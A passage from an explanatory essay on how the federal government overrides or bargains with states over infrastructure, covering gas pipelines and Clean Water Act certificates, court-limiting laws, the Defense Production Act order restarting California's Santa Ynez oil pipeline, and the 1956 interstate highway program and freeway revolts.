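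The dissenters accepted that the United States could condemn New Jersey's land and then hand it to the company. Their rule would have required a federal official to bring the lawsuit and take responsibility for it, which might have made the government more selective. The pipeline groups thought this approach would not work, because section 7(h) gives only the company the right to condemn.

After PennEast won the right to take New Jersey's property, the state's attorney general told NBC New York that the state still had other legal challenges. Three months later PennEast abandoned the pipeline, saying it still lacked permits for the New Jersey section, including a water-quality certificate. The company needed that certificate from the state to build across New Jersey's streams.

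### The veto that survived: section 401

That permission is the state certificate required by section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A state must act within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after receiving the application, or it loses the right to refuse. If it does refuse, it must give a reason connected to water, and the company can challenge the denial directly in a federal appeals court. Unlike the coastal law, section 401 has no exception for national security. When Congress strengthened FERC's role in gas projects in 2005, it expressly preserved the states' authority under the Clean Water Act.

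The Constitution Pipeline tested this authority in New York. The pipeline company Williams and its partners planned to carry gas about 124 miles from northeastern Pennsylvania to a connection west of Albany. FERC's certificate, issued in December 2014, required the company to obtain its remaining permits before construction but let it use eminent domain while New York was still considering the water permit. In March 2016, contractors guarded by federal marshals cut down sugar maples that the Holleran family tapped for syrup in New Milford, Pennsylvania. New York denied the water permit the next month, and the pipeline never reached the Hollerans' land.

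New York's environmental department explained that the company had not shown how it would protect the 251 streams on the route. The department had asked whether workers could drill beneath the streams instead of digging trenches through them, but the company had ruled out studying this for most streams less than 30 feet wide. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the denial, finding that the missing information was reason enough for it. The court did not consider whether New York's governor also disliked the pipeline for other reasons, such as its effect on the climate.

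The company then argued that the state had acted too late. It had twice withdrawn and resubmitted its application, which restarted the state's one-year deadline, and FERC at first accepted this practice. In 2019, however, another appeals court held in a case about dams on the Klamath River that California and Oregon had lost their authority by agreeing to a similar arrangement. FERC applied that reasoning to Constitution and decided that New York had waited too long, which overcame the denial more than three years after the state issued it. Williams and its partners canceled the project anyway in February 2020, saying that the expected return no longer justified the investment. New York's refusal had failed, but it delayed the line long enough for the owners to give up.

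On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. He claimed in the order that state and local policies in the Northeast and on the West Coast endangered national defense. Trump also called for the Constitution Pipeline to be built, and Williams applied to New York again that year. Williams still needed the state's certificate despite the emergency declaration, and it withdrew the application in November without building the line.

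The same month, New York approved a different Williams project, an undersea line to supply New York City that the state had rejected in 2020. In May, when Trump administration officials let work resume on an offshore wind farm near New York, they had suggested that Governor Kathy Hochul was willing to allow new pipelines. Hochul denied having made a deal over any particular pipeline. If there was a deal, federal officials made it because they still needed the state's consent.

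Congress could remove that need. In December 2025 the House passed H.R. 3668, which would make other agencies defer to FERC on the scope of environmental reviews for gas pipelines. It would also drop the requirement for a separate section 401 certificate and let states propose conditions to FERC instead. The bill would apply to ordinary commercial pipelines without requiring a finding that they serve national defense.

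## Emergency orders and laws written for one project

H.R. 3668 would change the rules for every interstate gas pipeline, but Congress has also ended disputes over particular projects by passing laws that set aside the legal obstacles and limit what judges may review. If Congress has not passed such a law, a president may use an existing one to order a company to operate despite a state's objections. The Trump administration did this in March 2026 to restart an oil pipeline near Santa Barbara, California, which had not carried oil since a spill in 2015.

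### Three laws that limited the courts

| | Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act (1973) | REAL ID Act, section 102 (2005) | Fiscal Responsibility Act, section 324 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Oil pipeline across Alaska | Barriers and roads on the national border | Mountain Valley gas pipeline |
| What the law set aside | Further NEPA review and most lawsuits over federal permits | Any legal requirement that the Secretary of Homeland Security chooses to waive | Lawsuits over federal permits, and over state permits issued under federal law |
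| Claims opponents could still bring | The act is invalid, or an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the act | The Secretary violated the Constitution | The section is invalid, or an official exceeded it |
| Where they could bring them | A federal trial court within 60 days, then the Supreme Court | A federal trial court within 60 days, then the Supreme Court if it agrees to hear the case | The federal appeals court in Washington, DC |

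#### The Trans-Alaska pipeline

In 1968 oil companies found North America's largest oil field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast. They planned an 800-mile pipeline south to the port of Valdez. Environmental groups sued, and in 1970 a federal judge blocked construction, partly because the Interior Department had not studied the whole project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The department published a long study in 1972, but in February 1973 an appeals court stopped the pipeline because a 1920 law allowed a right-of-way of only 25 feet on each side of the pipe, and the builders needed more. The judges left the NEPA question undecided, so opponents could raise it again even if Congress allowed a wider strip.

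Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska proposed an amendment to prevent this by declaring that the project needed no more NEPA review. On July 17, 1973, the Senate split 49 to 49 on it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. The Senate then passed the whole bill 77 to 20. Many senators evidently wanted the pipeline but did not want to take the dispute away from the courts.

Arab oil producers began their embargo of the United States in October, three months after the tied vote. In November Congress gave the bill final approval by 361 to 14 in the House and 80 to 5 in the Senate. The embargo may account for those margins, but the limits on the courts were already in the bill when it began. Supporters had won the tied vote with a weaker security claim, repeated in the act's findings, that the country had an "increasing dependence upon insecure foreign sources" of oil.

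Alaska's government wanted the pipeline and its revenue, so the act overrode no state refusal. Congress had already extinguished Native land claims in 1971 in exchange for about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. The people who lost in 1973 were mainly environmental groups, whose only power was to delay the project in court. The act did give them one safeguard by making the pipeline's owners liable for spills even when they were not at fault. Oil began to flow in 1977.

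#### The border waiver

The border law followed a state agency's objection. By 2004 the federal government had built most of a 14-mile barrier near San Diego. To finish it, engineers planned to fill a canyon called Smuggler's Gulch. The California Coastal Commission objected under the Coastal Zone Management Act, saying the fill would harm a protected estuary. A 1996 law let officials waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act for border barriers, but not the Coastal Zone Management Act.

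Congress responded in 2005 by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" that stood in the way of quick construction. Supporters presented the bill as a defense against terrorism and attached it to a spending bill for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Senate passed the spending bill 100 to 0 without voting on the waiver separately.

The waiver can end a lawsuit that the government is losing. In October 2007 federal judge Ellen Huvelle halted work on a fence through a conservation area on the San Pedro River in Arizona because of a NEPA complaint. About two weeks later Secretary Michael Chertoff waived NEPA and more than a dozen other laws, and construction resumed. Conservation groups then argued that only Congress could repeal a law and that it had unconstitutionally given an official that power. Huvelle rejected the argument, and the Supreme Court declined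 to hear the case.

In 2008 Chertoff waived more than 30 laws for about 470 miles of the border, along with state and local rules on the same subjects. El Paso County, a local water district and the Ysleta del Sur Pueblo, a Native American tribe, challenged the waiver and lost. Judges kept slightly more authority than the text of the waiver law suggests. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit considered whether that law covered particular barriers in California, and ruled that it did.

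Even when the government could waive every law to build a border fence, landowners could still demand payment and Congress still controlled the budget. When Congress refused to give President Trump all the money he wanted for a border wall in 2019, he declared a national emergency to take some of it from military construction.

#### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

The Mountain Valley Pipeline runs 303 miles from West Virginia to southern Virginia. FERC approved it in 2017, but the federal appeals court in Richmond repeatedly threw out other permits, including those covering a national forest crossing and the protection of endangered fish. In April 2023 the court struck down West Virginia's water-quality certificate. By then the builders had laid most of the pipe and spent far more than planned.

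Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia got a section on the pipeline into a bill to raise the federal debt limit, which Congress had to pass within days to avoid a default. Section 324 approved all the pipeline's existing federal permits and gave the Army 21 days to issue any it still needed. It also barred courts from hearing pending cases against those permits. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia tried to remove the section and lost the vote 30 to 69.

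Opponents argued that Congress was deciding their lawsuits itself. Under *United States v. Klein* (1872), Congress may change the law that applies to a case but may not tell judges how to decide it under the old law. The Richmond court issued orders halting construction in July while it considered the argument. The Supreme Court lifted those orders later that month without explanation, and the Richmond judges dismissed the cases in August. Judge Roger Gregory agreed that the court had to dismiss them but worried that Congress had found a way to decide particular cases for particular litigants. The pipeline opened in June 2024.

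In Section 324, Congress called the pipeline necessary "in the national interest", but the reasons it gave were gas supply, prices and lower carbon emissions, not defense. Congress could override opponents without any security claim, as with the gas pipeline law of 1947. It also had the support of both state governments, which had granted the water certificates that opponents were challenging. Of the three laws, only the border waiver overrode a state agency that had objected. It was also the broadest, and the one whose supporters relied most on security.

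### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months after the Korean War began. The original act let the president requisition property and control wages and prices, but most of those powers lapsed in 1953. Section 101, still in force, lets the president require companies to perform contracts that serve national defense before their other contracts. For example, a steelmaker may have to fill a shipyard's order before a carmaker's. The president may also "allocate" materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for defense.

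In 1975, Congress added a provision that lets the president use both powers to increase domestic energy supplies, after finding that the resources involved are scarce and essential and that there is no other reasonable way to do so. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used the act to make gas suppliers keep selling to a utility that was close to bankruptcy. Section 707 of the act protects a company from "damages or penalties" for anything it does to comply with an order. None of these provisions mentions state permits.

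The Supreme Court set the main limit on such orders in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that troops in Korea needed the steel. He did not use the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property, because his lawyers thought the procedure was too slow. The Court ruled six to three that he had acted unlawfully. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

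Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes, so Truman was in the weakest position, even during a war.

Under *Youngstown*, the wording of the statute is therefore decisive. A president may give orders that a law authorizes but cannot use an emergency to make up for a missing law. The Defense Production Act does not require an emergency, a position the Justice Department has held since 1982.

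### The Santa Ynez pipeline

In May 2015 a corroded pipeline owned by Plains All American ruptured near Refugio State Beach, in Santa Barbara County. It spilled more than 100,000 gallons of crude oil, about 21,000 of which ran into a culvert and a ditch that drains to the ocean (Velie 2026, *Company can pump oil off Santa Barbara coast, judge rules*). The pipeline had carried oil from the Santa Ynez Unit, a group of three platforms in federal waters, so the platforms shut down too.

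In 2020 Plains settled claims by the United States and California through a court-enforceable consent decree. The decree required the State Fire Marshal, who regulated pipelines within California, to approve any restart. Sable Offshore, a Houston company, bought the pipeline and platforms in 2024 and took on obligations under the decree. It repaired the pipeline and began producing oil from one platform in May 2025, but it could not send the oil through the pipeline.

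State of California's *Summary of State Regulation of Crude Oil Pipelines in Santa Barbara County* (2026) names nine state bodies with some authority over the project. Several had cooperated. Wildlife officials approved Sable's plans for responding to spills in March 2025, and the parks department let Sable dig up and repair pipe in a state park that May. The main remaining obstacles were these:

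| State body | What Sable needed | Position before the federal order |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Commission | A permit for work near the coast | Ordered Sable to stop in April 2025 and fined it about $18 million |
| State Fire Marshal | Approval to restart | Told Sable in October 2025 that it had not met safety conditions |
| Parks department | A new easement for four miles of pipe in Gaviota State Park, to replace one that expired in 2016 | Was still studying the request |
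| Santa Barbara County Superior Court | Proof that Sable had every required approval | Barred a restart until ten court days after Sable gave notice that it did |

Sable kept working after the Coastal Commission's order and never applied for the permit. It challenged the order in court and lost in October 2025. An appeals court later upheld an injunction enforcing the order.

#### The federal takeover of pipeline safety

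The Trump administration first removed the state Fire Marshal's authority over the pipeline. On December 17, 2025, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the federal Transportation Department, declared the pipeline interstate and took over its regulation. The pipeline lies entirely within California, but the agency treats it as one system with the lines that bring oil from federal waters. Within a week, PHMSA had approved Sable's restart plan and issued an emergency permit that exempted the company from some federal corrosion rules. The state had earlier offered similar waivers, with stricter terms on repairs before the restart.

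On December 31 the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the permit (Bloomberg Government, *Sable Gets Go-Ahead to Restart Controversial California Pipeline*, 2025). California sued in January, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the permit a "sham" and said there was "absolutely no emergency" (Bloomberg Government, *California Sues Trump Administration Over Sable Pipeline*).

Sable had federal permission but did not restart the pipeline for another ten weeks. PHMSA regulates pipeline safety and could not issue a coastal permit, give Sable an easement through a state park or cancel a state judge's injunction.

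#### The Justice Department's opinion

On December 12, Sable had asked the Energy Department to order it to operate, arguing that a federal order would conflict with California's restrictions and so displace them. The department asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, whether Sable was right.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (March 3, 2026) concluded that an order under the Act can override conflicting state law. The office reasoned that an order Congress has authorized has the force of federal law under the Supremacy Clause, so it can preempt state law even if Congress never mentioned preemption. It placed such an order in the strongest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power from *Youngstown*, in which the president acts with Congress's authorization.

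The office then had to show that Congress had authorized an order to produce oil, because to "allocate" something can mean only to distribute what already exists. It answered that the act also lets the president allocate services "in such manner" and "to such extent" as he thinks necessary, and that the act defines services to include any effort needed for the "production" of an industrial resource. The office reasoned that if he can allocate the work of producing oil, he can require a company to do it. It cited two trial court decisions holding that a Defense Production Act order displaced state law. Both involved meatpacking plants that stayed open under the order during the COVID-19 pandemic.

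The opinion describes two ways to override California law. The order could name the state laws that Sable should disregard, or it could tell Sable to start pumping immediately, which would override any state rule that made this impossible. Under the second method, a state law would still apply if Sable could obey both it and the order.

The office also relied on section 707's protection from damages and penalties. It compared this protection to the necessity defense, under which a person who trespasses to prevent a public disaster owes no damages. It reasoned that state regulation and lawsuits for damages both serve to reduce harm to others, so an order justified by national need could displace either. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because the section's text protects a company from liability after it has obeyed an order but does not excuse it in advance from getting a permit.

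The office also argued that section 707 would protect Sable from the consent decree's penalties, that the order would count as an event outside Sable's control, and that a court would probably have to change any term of the decree that conflicted with federal law.

The office added that judges probably could not review whether the order was necessary, because the act leaves that to the president. The executive branch's lawyers accepted Sable's account of California's conduct, noting that they could not verify it. They later corrected a statement that Sable was a party to the consent decree.

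#### The order and the restart

Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order on March 13, when the United States was at war with Iran and oil prices were rising. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) claimed that California's dependence on foreign oil endangered military bases on the West Coast. More than 60 percent of the oil refined in the state came from abroad, much of it through the Strait of Hormuz. Sable could produce about 50,000 barrels a day, which would raise the state's own output by 15 percent.

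The claim about foreign oil was specific enough to check, but the department did not say how much of Sable's oil the bases would use. The full 50,000 barrels a day was also not available immediately. In August, Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations* estimated that six wells were producing about 6,000 barrels a day.

Sable began pumping oil through the pipeline on March 14. The same day, the parks department denied its request for an easement and told the company to meet certain conditions within two days or remove the pipe from Gaviota State Park. The state then sued Sable for trespass, asked a federal judge to enforce the consent decree, and on March 23 sued the Energy Department over the order. The judge refused to stop the oil while he considered the decree, so the pipeline kept running.

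#### Three judges, three readings

Donna Geck, the state judge who had barred the restart in 2025, ruled first. Sable asked her to lift her injunction because of the federal order, and she refused in April, writing that nothing in the Defense Production Act lets a company under such an order break other laws. The Miami Herald's *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority in oil pipeline* (2026) reported that she would also consider whether Sable was in contempt of court. Sable moved the case to federal court in May, before she held a hearing on contempt.

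In July a federal judge, Dolly Gee, dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County for denying it permits. Gee described the Defense Production Act as a law about which contracts a company must perform first. Sable had not identified any contract it would have to put aside to obey the order, so she found no conflict between the order and the county's refusal. She let Sable try again and did not finally decide whether the act overrides local permits.

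Gee relied on *Hercules v. United States*, a 1994 appeals court decision about companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders and wanted the government to cover their legal costs. The court read section 707 narrowly, as protecting a company that breaks one contract to perform another. On this reading, the act would not help Sable, because its problem was a lack of permits, not a competing customer.

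Judge Stephen Wilson, who sits on the same federal court as Gee, took a much broader view on August 19. He refused to block the order, finding that California had not raised "even serious questions" about its validity, according to Sable Offshore's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). He agreed that Congress had not expressly allowed the president to override state permits, but held that the act implicitly gave him that power and that any state law that conflicted with Sable's ability to operate the pipeline had to give way. Wilson said *Hercules* was limited to liability that arises from changing the order of contracts or allocating resources. He disagreed with it to the extent that it ruled out all protection from injury claims.

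He also changed the consent decree to put PHMSA in the Fire Marshal's place, which ended the state agency's veto (Farah, 2026, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*). PHMSA must apply safety standards that California's legislature wrote. Wilson called this arrangement "unusual" but thought it necessary to protect both energy security and the coast. Sable must also report regularly to the state. The parks department may not take legal action to stop Sable from operating the pipeline under the order.

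Wilson found that Sable had violated the decree "without justification" by restarting the pipeline without the Fire Marshal's approval. He fined it $1.449 million, although the Justice Department had predicted that section 707 would prevent such a penalty. He declined to shut the pipeline down, because PHMSA had since replaced the Fire Marshal as the agency whose approval Sable needed, and had approved the restart.

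Wilson sent the environmental groups' case back to state court, where Geck had issued her injunction. But he said state judges could not enforce state laws that might burden Sable's compliance with the federal order. This apparently left the injunction with little practical force.

#### The appeals

California appealed the next day. Goldberg (2026), in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, reported that the state's opening brief was due on September 18 and the federal government's answer on October 16. Lawyers told Goldberg they could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the Defense Production Act displaces state laws on energy projects. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, said no court had read the act as broadly as Wilson did. He added that the government deserved no deference, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must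 interpret statutes for themselves. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the case could go either way.

The government's best argument is the Defense Production Act's definition of services, which includes production and leaves much to the president's judgment. An order to produce oil would also achieve little if a state agency could forbid the company to carry it out. California can answer that Congress has written security overrides into other laws when it wanted them. The Cole Act let the president authorize the taking of land in states that had refused to allow it. The Coastal Zone Management Act lets the Secretary of Commerce lift a state's objection to a project that is necessary for national security. If the Defense Production Act already allowed presidents to set aside state permits for any energy company, Congress would have had less need to write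 that exception.

California seems to have the better case on the statute's text. Section 101 describes how to direct resources among competing users, and Congress did not include state regulators among those users. But the order did direct the use of the pipeline's capacity, and judges often read defense statutes generously. If the Ninth Circuit finds the act does not authorize the order, the government would have to rely on the president's own constitutional powers, as Truman did unsuccessfully.

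Even if a court struck down the order, the Fire Marshal might not regain his veto. California has a separate case in the Ninth Circuit over PHMSA's takeover. Mealey's *Calif. Asks 9th Circuit To Vacate Pipeline Orders* (2026) reports that at the July 2026 hearing, the federal government argued that a new permit had made the dispute moot. PHMSA had issued that permit two weeks earlier without calling it an emergency measure, and it runs until June 2036 (PHMSA, 2026). California challenged the permit in July. Environmental groups filed their own suit on September 22, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over Sable's restart of oil production* (2026).

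Even if the federal government won completely, states could still use the permit authority they hold under federal laws such as the Clean Water Act, Coleman told Goldberg. An order under the Defense Production Act may displace a state's own laws, but it does not repeal another act of Congress. With such an order in place, New York could still have refused the Constitution Pipeline a water certificate, and the Mountain Valley Pipeline would still have needed Congress to pass a law like section 324. Most of California's objections at Santa Ynez rested on state law, which made them easier to override.

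## Interstate highways: federal money and the defense label

The federal government got the interstate highways built by paying the states to cooperate, so it did not have to override them as it did at Santa Ynez. Under the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, it covered 90 percent of the cost of a network that Congress named the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways. A state could turn the money down, but that was expensive. Residents of several cities stopped highways through their neighborhoods, even though these too were officially defense highways.

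### How the 1956 act shifted decisions

The act authorized 41,000 miles of highway, which Congress expected the states to finish in about 13 years. Taxes on fuel, tires and trucks went into a new Highway Trust Fund to pay for the work. State highway departments chose the routes, acquired the land and built the roads. The Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, approved their plans and reimbursed them. If a state could not acquire land quickly enough, the federal government could condemn it under the 1931 law used at Oak Ridge, but only at the state's request.

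Cities had much less say. State officials often consulted mayors and downtown business owners, many of whom wanted highways that would relieve traffic and clear away poor neighborhoods. The act required a public hearing when a highway would pass through or around a town, but the state did not have to act on what residents said. Rex Whitton, the federal highway administrator, wrote in 1965 that hearings were "not intended to be popular referendums" (Mohl 2002, *The Interstates and the Cities*).

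Before 1956, the federal government had usually paid half the cost of the highways it supported. The new formula made refusal much more expensive for a state, as the example of a $100 million segment shows:

| | Even split | 1956 act |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government pays | $50 million | $90 million |
| State pays | $50 million | $10 million |
| Federal money the state loses by refusing | $50 million | $90 million |

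Suppose state officials think the segment is worth $30 million to their state, after subtracting the harm to the neighborhoods in its path. Under an even split they would refuse it, because the state would have to pay $50 million. Under the 1956 act the state would pay only $10 million, so they would build it and come out $20 million ahead. Refusing would not lower the federal fuel tax either, so the state's drivers would go on paying for highways elsewhere. Weingroff's *The Greatest Decade 1956-1966* reports that critics called the resulting attitude "90-itis", because states had little reason to economize when the federal government paid nine-tenths of the bill.

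States also had little reason to consider the full harm. The House had voted to let them share the cost of moving families with the federal government, but the Senate removed the provision. Homeowners received the market price of their houses, while tenants usually received nothing.

Under the act, states could still refuse interstate highways, but they would forgo federal money by doing so. Recent threats to withhold federal funds over state AI laws similarly make it more expensive for states to keep those laws.

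### The word "Defense"

The Bureau of Public Roads proposed a national highway network in 1939 to meet both "the requirements of the national defense in time of war" and the growth of peacetime traffic. A 1944 law required officials to choose up to 40,000 miles of routes that would connect the main cities and serve national defense. But Congress did not create a program to pay for the highways until 1956, so the defense purpose was evidently not enough to get them built.

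Section 108 of the 1956 act declared that finishing the interstate system early was "essential to the national interest" and added "and Defense" to the system's name. The section did not let officials override any state or local law.

President Eisenhower had military reasons for wanting better roads. In 1919 he joined an Army convoy that took two months to cross the country, and during the Second World War he admired Germany's autobahns. The Eisenhower Presidential Library's *Interstate Highway System* notes that he considered such highways essential to a strong defense. Supporters also argued that the roads would "permit quick evacuation of target areas" in an atomic attack, as quoted in HISTORY.com's *The Interstate Highway System* (2010).

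Mohl gives more weight to civilian motives. Suburban commuters were stuck in traffic. Carmakers, oil companies, truckers and construction unions expected business and jobs, and mayors hoped to revive their downtowns. Eisenhower's economic advisers wanted a public works program that they could speed up in a recession. In *Interstate* (1979), the historian Mark Rose also describes a long contest among truckers, motorists, engineers and planners over what the highways were for and who should pay for them.

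The votes in Congress support these historians. A highway bill failed in 1955 because the groups that wanted the roads did not want to pay for them. After they compromised on taxes, the Senate passed the 1956 bill by 89 to 1. Weingroff found no opposition to the highway system itself in either year's debates, so supporters did not need a security claim to win over doubters.

The military does not seem to have determined the roads' design. In July 1956 the Bureau and the state highway officials agreed on standards based on the civilian traffic they expected in 1975, with at least 14 feet of clearance under bridges. This was too low for some military loads, so the Defense Department asked for more room, and in 1960 the Bureau raised the minimum to 16 feet. In each city, only one interstate route had to meet the higher standard, so the armed forces needed a way through or around the city, but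 not several freeways meeting downtown.

Eisenhower apparently doubted that the downtown freeways belonged in the program. His public works adviser, General John Bragdon, wanted to cut them because they cost as much as $16 million a mile, against an average of $1 million between cities. Bragdon recorded the president as saying in November 1959 that long-distance travel and defense were paramount and that routes within cities were mainly the cities' responsibility. When word of possible cuts got out, mayors across the country protested.

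At a White House meeting in April 1960, the highway administrator used a 1955 book of maps to remind Eisenhower that Congress had approved the urban routes. By Bragdon's account, Eisenhower disliked the result but conceded that the maps "had sold the program to Congress". Bragdon was not a neutral witness, and Eisenhower had earlier spoken in favor of relieving city traffic. But the urban routes survived because cities and members of Congress wanted them. A strict focus on defense would have counted against many of these routes.

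### Who lost their homes

In the early 1960s, federal highway construction forced about 33,000 families a year out of their homes, mostly in cities. By 1969 it was destroying more than 62,000 housing units a year, units that may have housed as many as 200,000 people. Observers in the mid-1960s generally expected the whole system to force out about a million people.

Mohl describes the people displaced by highways as overwhelmingly poor and Black. He supports this with figures from individual cities, not a national breakdown by race. In Camden, New Jersey, one freeway displaced 1,289 families, 1,093 of which belonged to minority groups. Interstate 94 forced out a seventh of the Black population of St. Paul, Minnesota. In Miami, one interchange destroyed the homes of about 10,000 people in Overtown, the center of the city's Black community. Highways also ran through white working-class districts,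 including a largely Jewish part of the Bronx and Boston's Italian North End.

Land in poor neighborhoods was cheap, and residents had little political power. Many officials also wanted to clear what they called slums, and a highway could do that. In Miami, state planners dropped an earlier route along an abandoned railroad and moved the highway into Overtown, saying this would leave room for the business district to expand.

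There is some evidence that officials in Montgomery, Alabama, chose a route to punish civil rights leaders. A Black minister, George Curry, told federal officials that the state highway director, Samuel Englehardt, had said he intended to get the church of Ralph Abernathy, a close adviser to Martin Luther King. Englehardt was a leader of the segregationist White Citizens' Council. Curry is the only source for the remark. His petition, signed by 1,150 people, proposed another route through mostly vacant land. Whitton advised Englehardt to "let the dust settle for about six months" and then build the highway as planned.

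Black residents of Nashville won a temporary court order against Interstate 40 in 1967, the first time a claim of racial discrimination had halted a highway. They then lost the case, and the state built the road through their neighborhood.

Congress gradually required states to do more for people displaced by highways. A 1962 law required states to help families move, but this requirement took effect only in July 1965, after states had built many of the urban highways. A 1968 law required states to make decent replacement housing available before they took homes.

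### The freeway revolts

Protests, which journalists and historians call the freeway revolts, eventually spread to at least 50 cities. In the spring of 1968, federal officials began asking their field offices to report each new dispute within 48 hours, and by June they had 123 reports.

#### San Francisco and New Orleans

San Francisco's local government could veto freeways because California law required local approval to close a street, and the state could not build a freeway through the city without closing many. In January 1959 its Board of Supervisors, the elected city and county council, voted to oppose all the freeways still planned for the city, including the rest of the Embarcadero Freeway, a double-decked road that separated the city from its waterfront. The board objected to the loss of homes, businesses and taxable property. Miami's local governments had no such veto, and Mohl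 doubts that they would have used one.

San Francisco's refusal helped Los Angeles get a freeway. A 1968 law let states exchange one interstate route for another, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Withdrawal-Substitution Program* (1998) records that California gave up 17.4 miles in San Francisco. The state used some of this mileage for the Century Freeway, which planners expected to displace 3,550 families, mainly in the Black neighborhoods of Watts and Willowbrook.

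In New Orleans, well-connected preservationists fought an elevated expressway along the Mississippi River at the edge of the French Quarter, the city's historic center. They had no veto, but Transportation Secretary John Volpe canceled the expressway in 1969. In 1966, Congress had created the Department of Transportation and given its secretary the final decision on interstate routes.

About a mile away, the state built an elevated section of Interstate 10 along Claiborne Avenue, the main street of Tremé, one of the country's oldest Black neighborhoods. *The Freeway Revolts* (Crockett, 2025) reports that Tremé lost about 200 oak trees, 100 businesses and 100 homes, and that many residents had not known about the plan. Some of the French Quarter's defenders had recommended Claiborne Avenue as an alternative to the riverfront.

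#### Boston

Cambridge, across the river from Boston, also had a veto, because Massachusetts law let any affected municipality block a highway. Cambridge alone kept refusing the Inner Belt, a planned loop around central Boston, and the state repealed the law in 1965. Cambridge residents then joined people from Boston, Somerville and the suburbs in a much larger campaign, in which Black activists were prominent. Thousands of campaigners marched on the state capitol in 1969, and opponents could soon also use NEPA, the environmental review law. Governor Francis Sargent canceled the Inner Belt and an extension of Interstate 95 in December 1972.

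#### Memphis and Overton Park

The Memphis city government accepted a route for Interstate 40 through Overton Park, despite local opposition. Federal officials had approved the route in 1956. The 342-acre park contained a zoo and 170 acres of forest. The six-lane highway would destroy 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. The city sold those 26 acres to the state for $2 million.

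Residents and conservation groups could not veto the sale, but a 1966 federal law gave them grounds to sue. Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act forbade the secretary to approve a highway through a public park unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative" and the plan minimized harm to the park. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Section 4(F)* traces the rule to a dispute over a freeway planned through San Antonio parkland, where engineers had thought using the park would do less harm than taking homes and businesses.

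Volpe approved the Memphis route in 1969 without explaining why the alternatives were unacceptable. Two lower courts accepted his decision, but the Supreme Court reversed them in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (Marshall, 1971). Marshall, writing for the Court, reasoned that a park would nearly always be the cheapest and least disruptive place for a highway, because the public already owned the land and nobody lived there. If officials could give those advantages the same weight as preserving the park, the law would accomplish nothing. A secretary could therefore approve a route through a park only after finding that every other route presented "unique problems".

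The Court sent the case back without forbidding the highway. It wanted a judge to examine the records the secretary had when he decided, because the government had relied on statements it prepared for the lawsuit. The state never met the standard that Marshall had set, and a later transportation secretary rejected its plan under that standard in 1977. Before giving up in January 1981, the state also considered a tunnel, which Tennessee Magazine says would have raised the cost of the route to as much as $320 million.

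#### Highway money for transit

While the Memphis dispute continued, Congress made it much cheaper to refuse a highway. Under the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1973, a governor and the local governments concerned could jointly ask the transportation secretary to withdraw an unbuilt urban segment. If the secretary found that the segment was not essential to "a unified and connected system", the area could spend an equal amount of federal money on public transit. In 1976, Congress let areas spend the money on other roads too. In the earlier example, the state could now refuse the highway without losing $90 million, if it had another suitable project.

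Boston made the first exchange in May 1974, giving up 24.7 miles of highway worth $638 million in federal money. By 1989 federal officials had approved 50 withdrawals, including the Overton Park segment. These covered 343 miles, less than 1 percent of the interstate system, but the federal share of their cost was nearly $9.8 billion.

Cities could not make the exchange alone. Mohl found that in most successful revolts, opponents had broad alliances, support from local politicians and newspapers, and a lawsuit, but they still often needed a judge, governor or senior federal official to stop the highway. Of the local governments in these four disputes, only San Francisco's stopped a highway with its own legal veto.

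### How far the routes changed

Nobody kept systematic records of where and when people opposed freeways, so Brinkman and Lin (2022), in *Freeway Revolts! The Quality of Life Effects of Highways*, looked for the effects of opposition in where states built the roads. They divided 50 cities into small census areas and measured the distance from each area to the nearest freeway planned on the 1955 maps and to the nearest one the state built. If states had followed the maps exactly, the correlation between the two distances would be 1.

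| Correlation between planned and built routes | Freeways opened 1955–1957 | All freeways opened by 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole metropolitan area | Above 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Within 10 miles of the city center | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The routes departed from the plan more over time, especially near city centers, where most of the revolts took place. This fits the history of the revolts but cannot show that protest caused any particular change. Later freeways were also more likely to follow rivers, coasts and railroad lines, where construction was probably cheaper. Brinkman and Lin considered whether states might have built the easy segments first, but found little evidence for this, partly because few planners had expected serious opposition.

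They also found that later freeways more often ran through neighborhoods that had been less densely populated, more heavily Black and less educated, possibly because residents there found it harder to use the new hearings and lawsuits. If so, the rules that protected some neighborhoods could have pushed highways into others.

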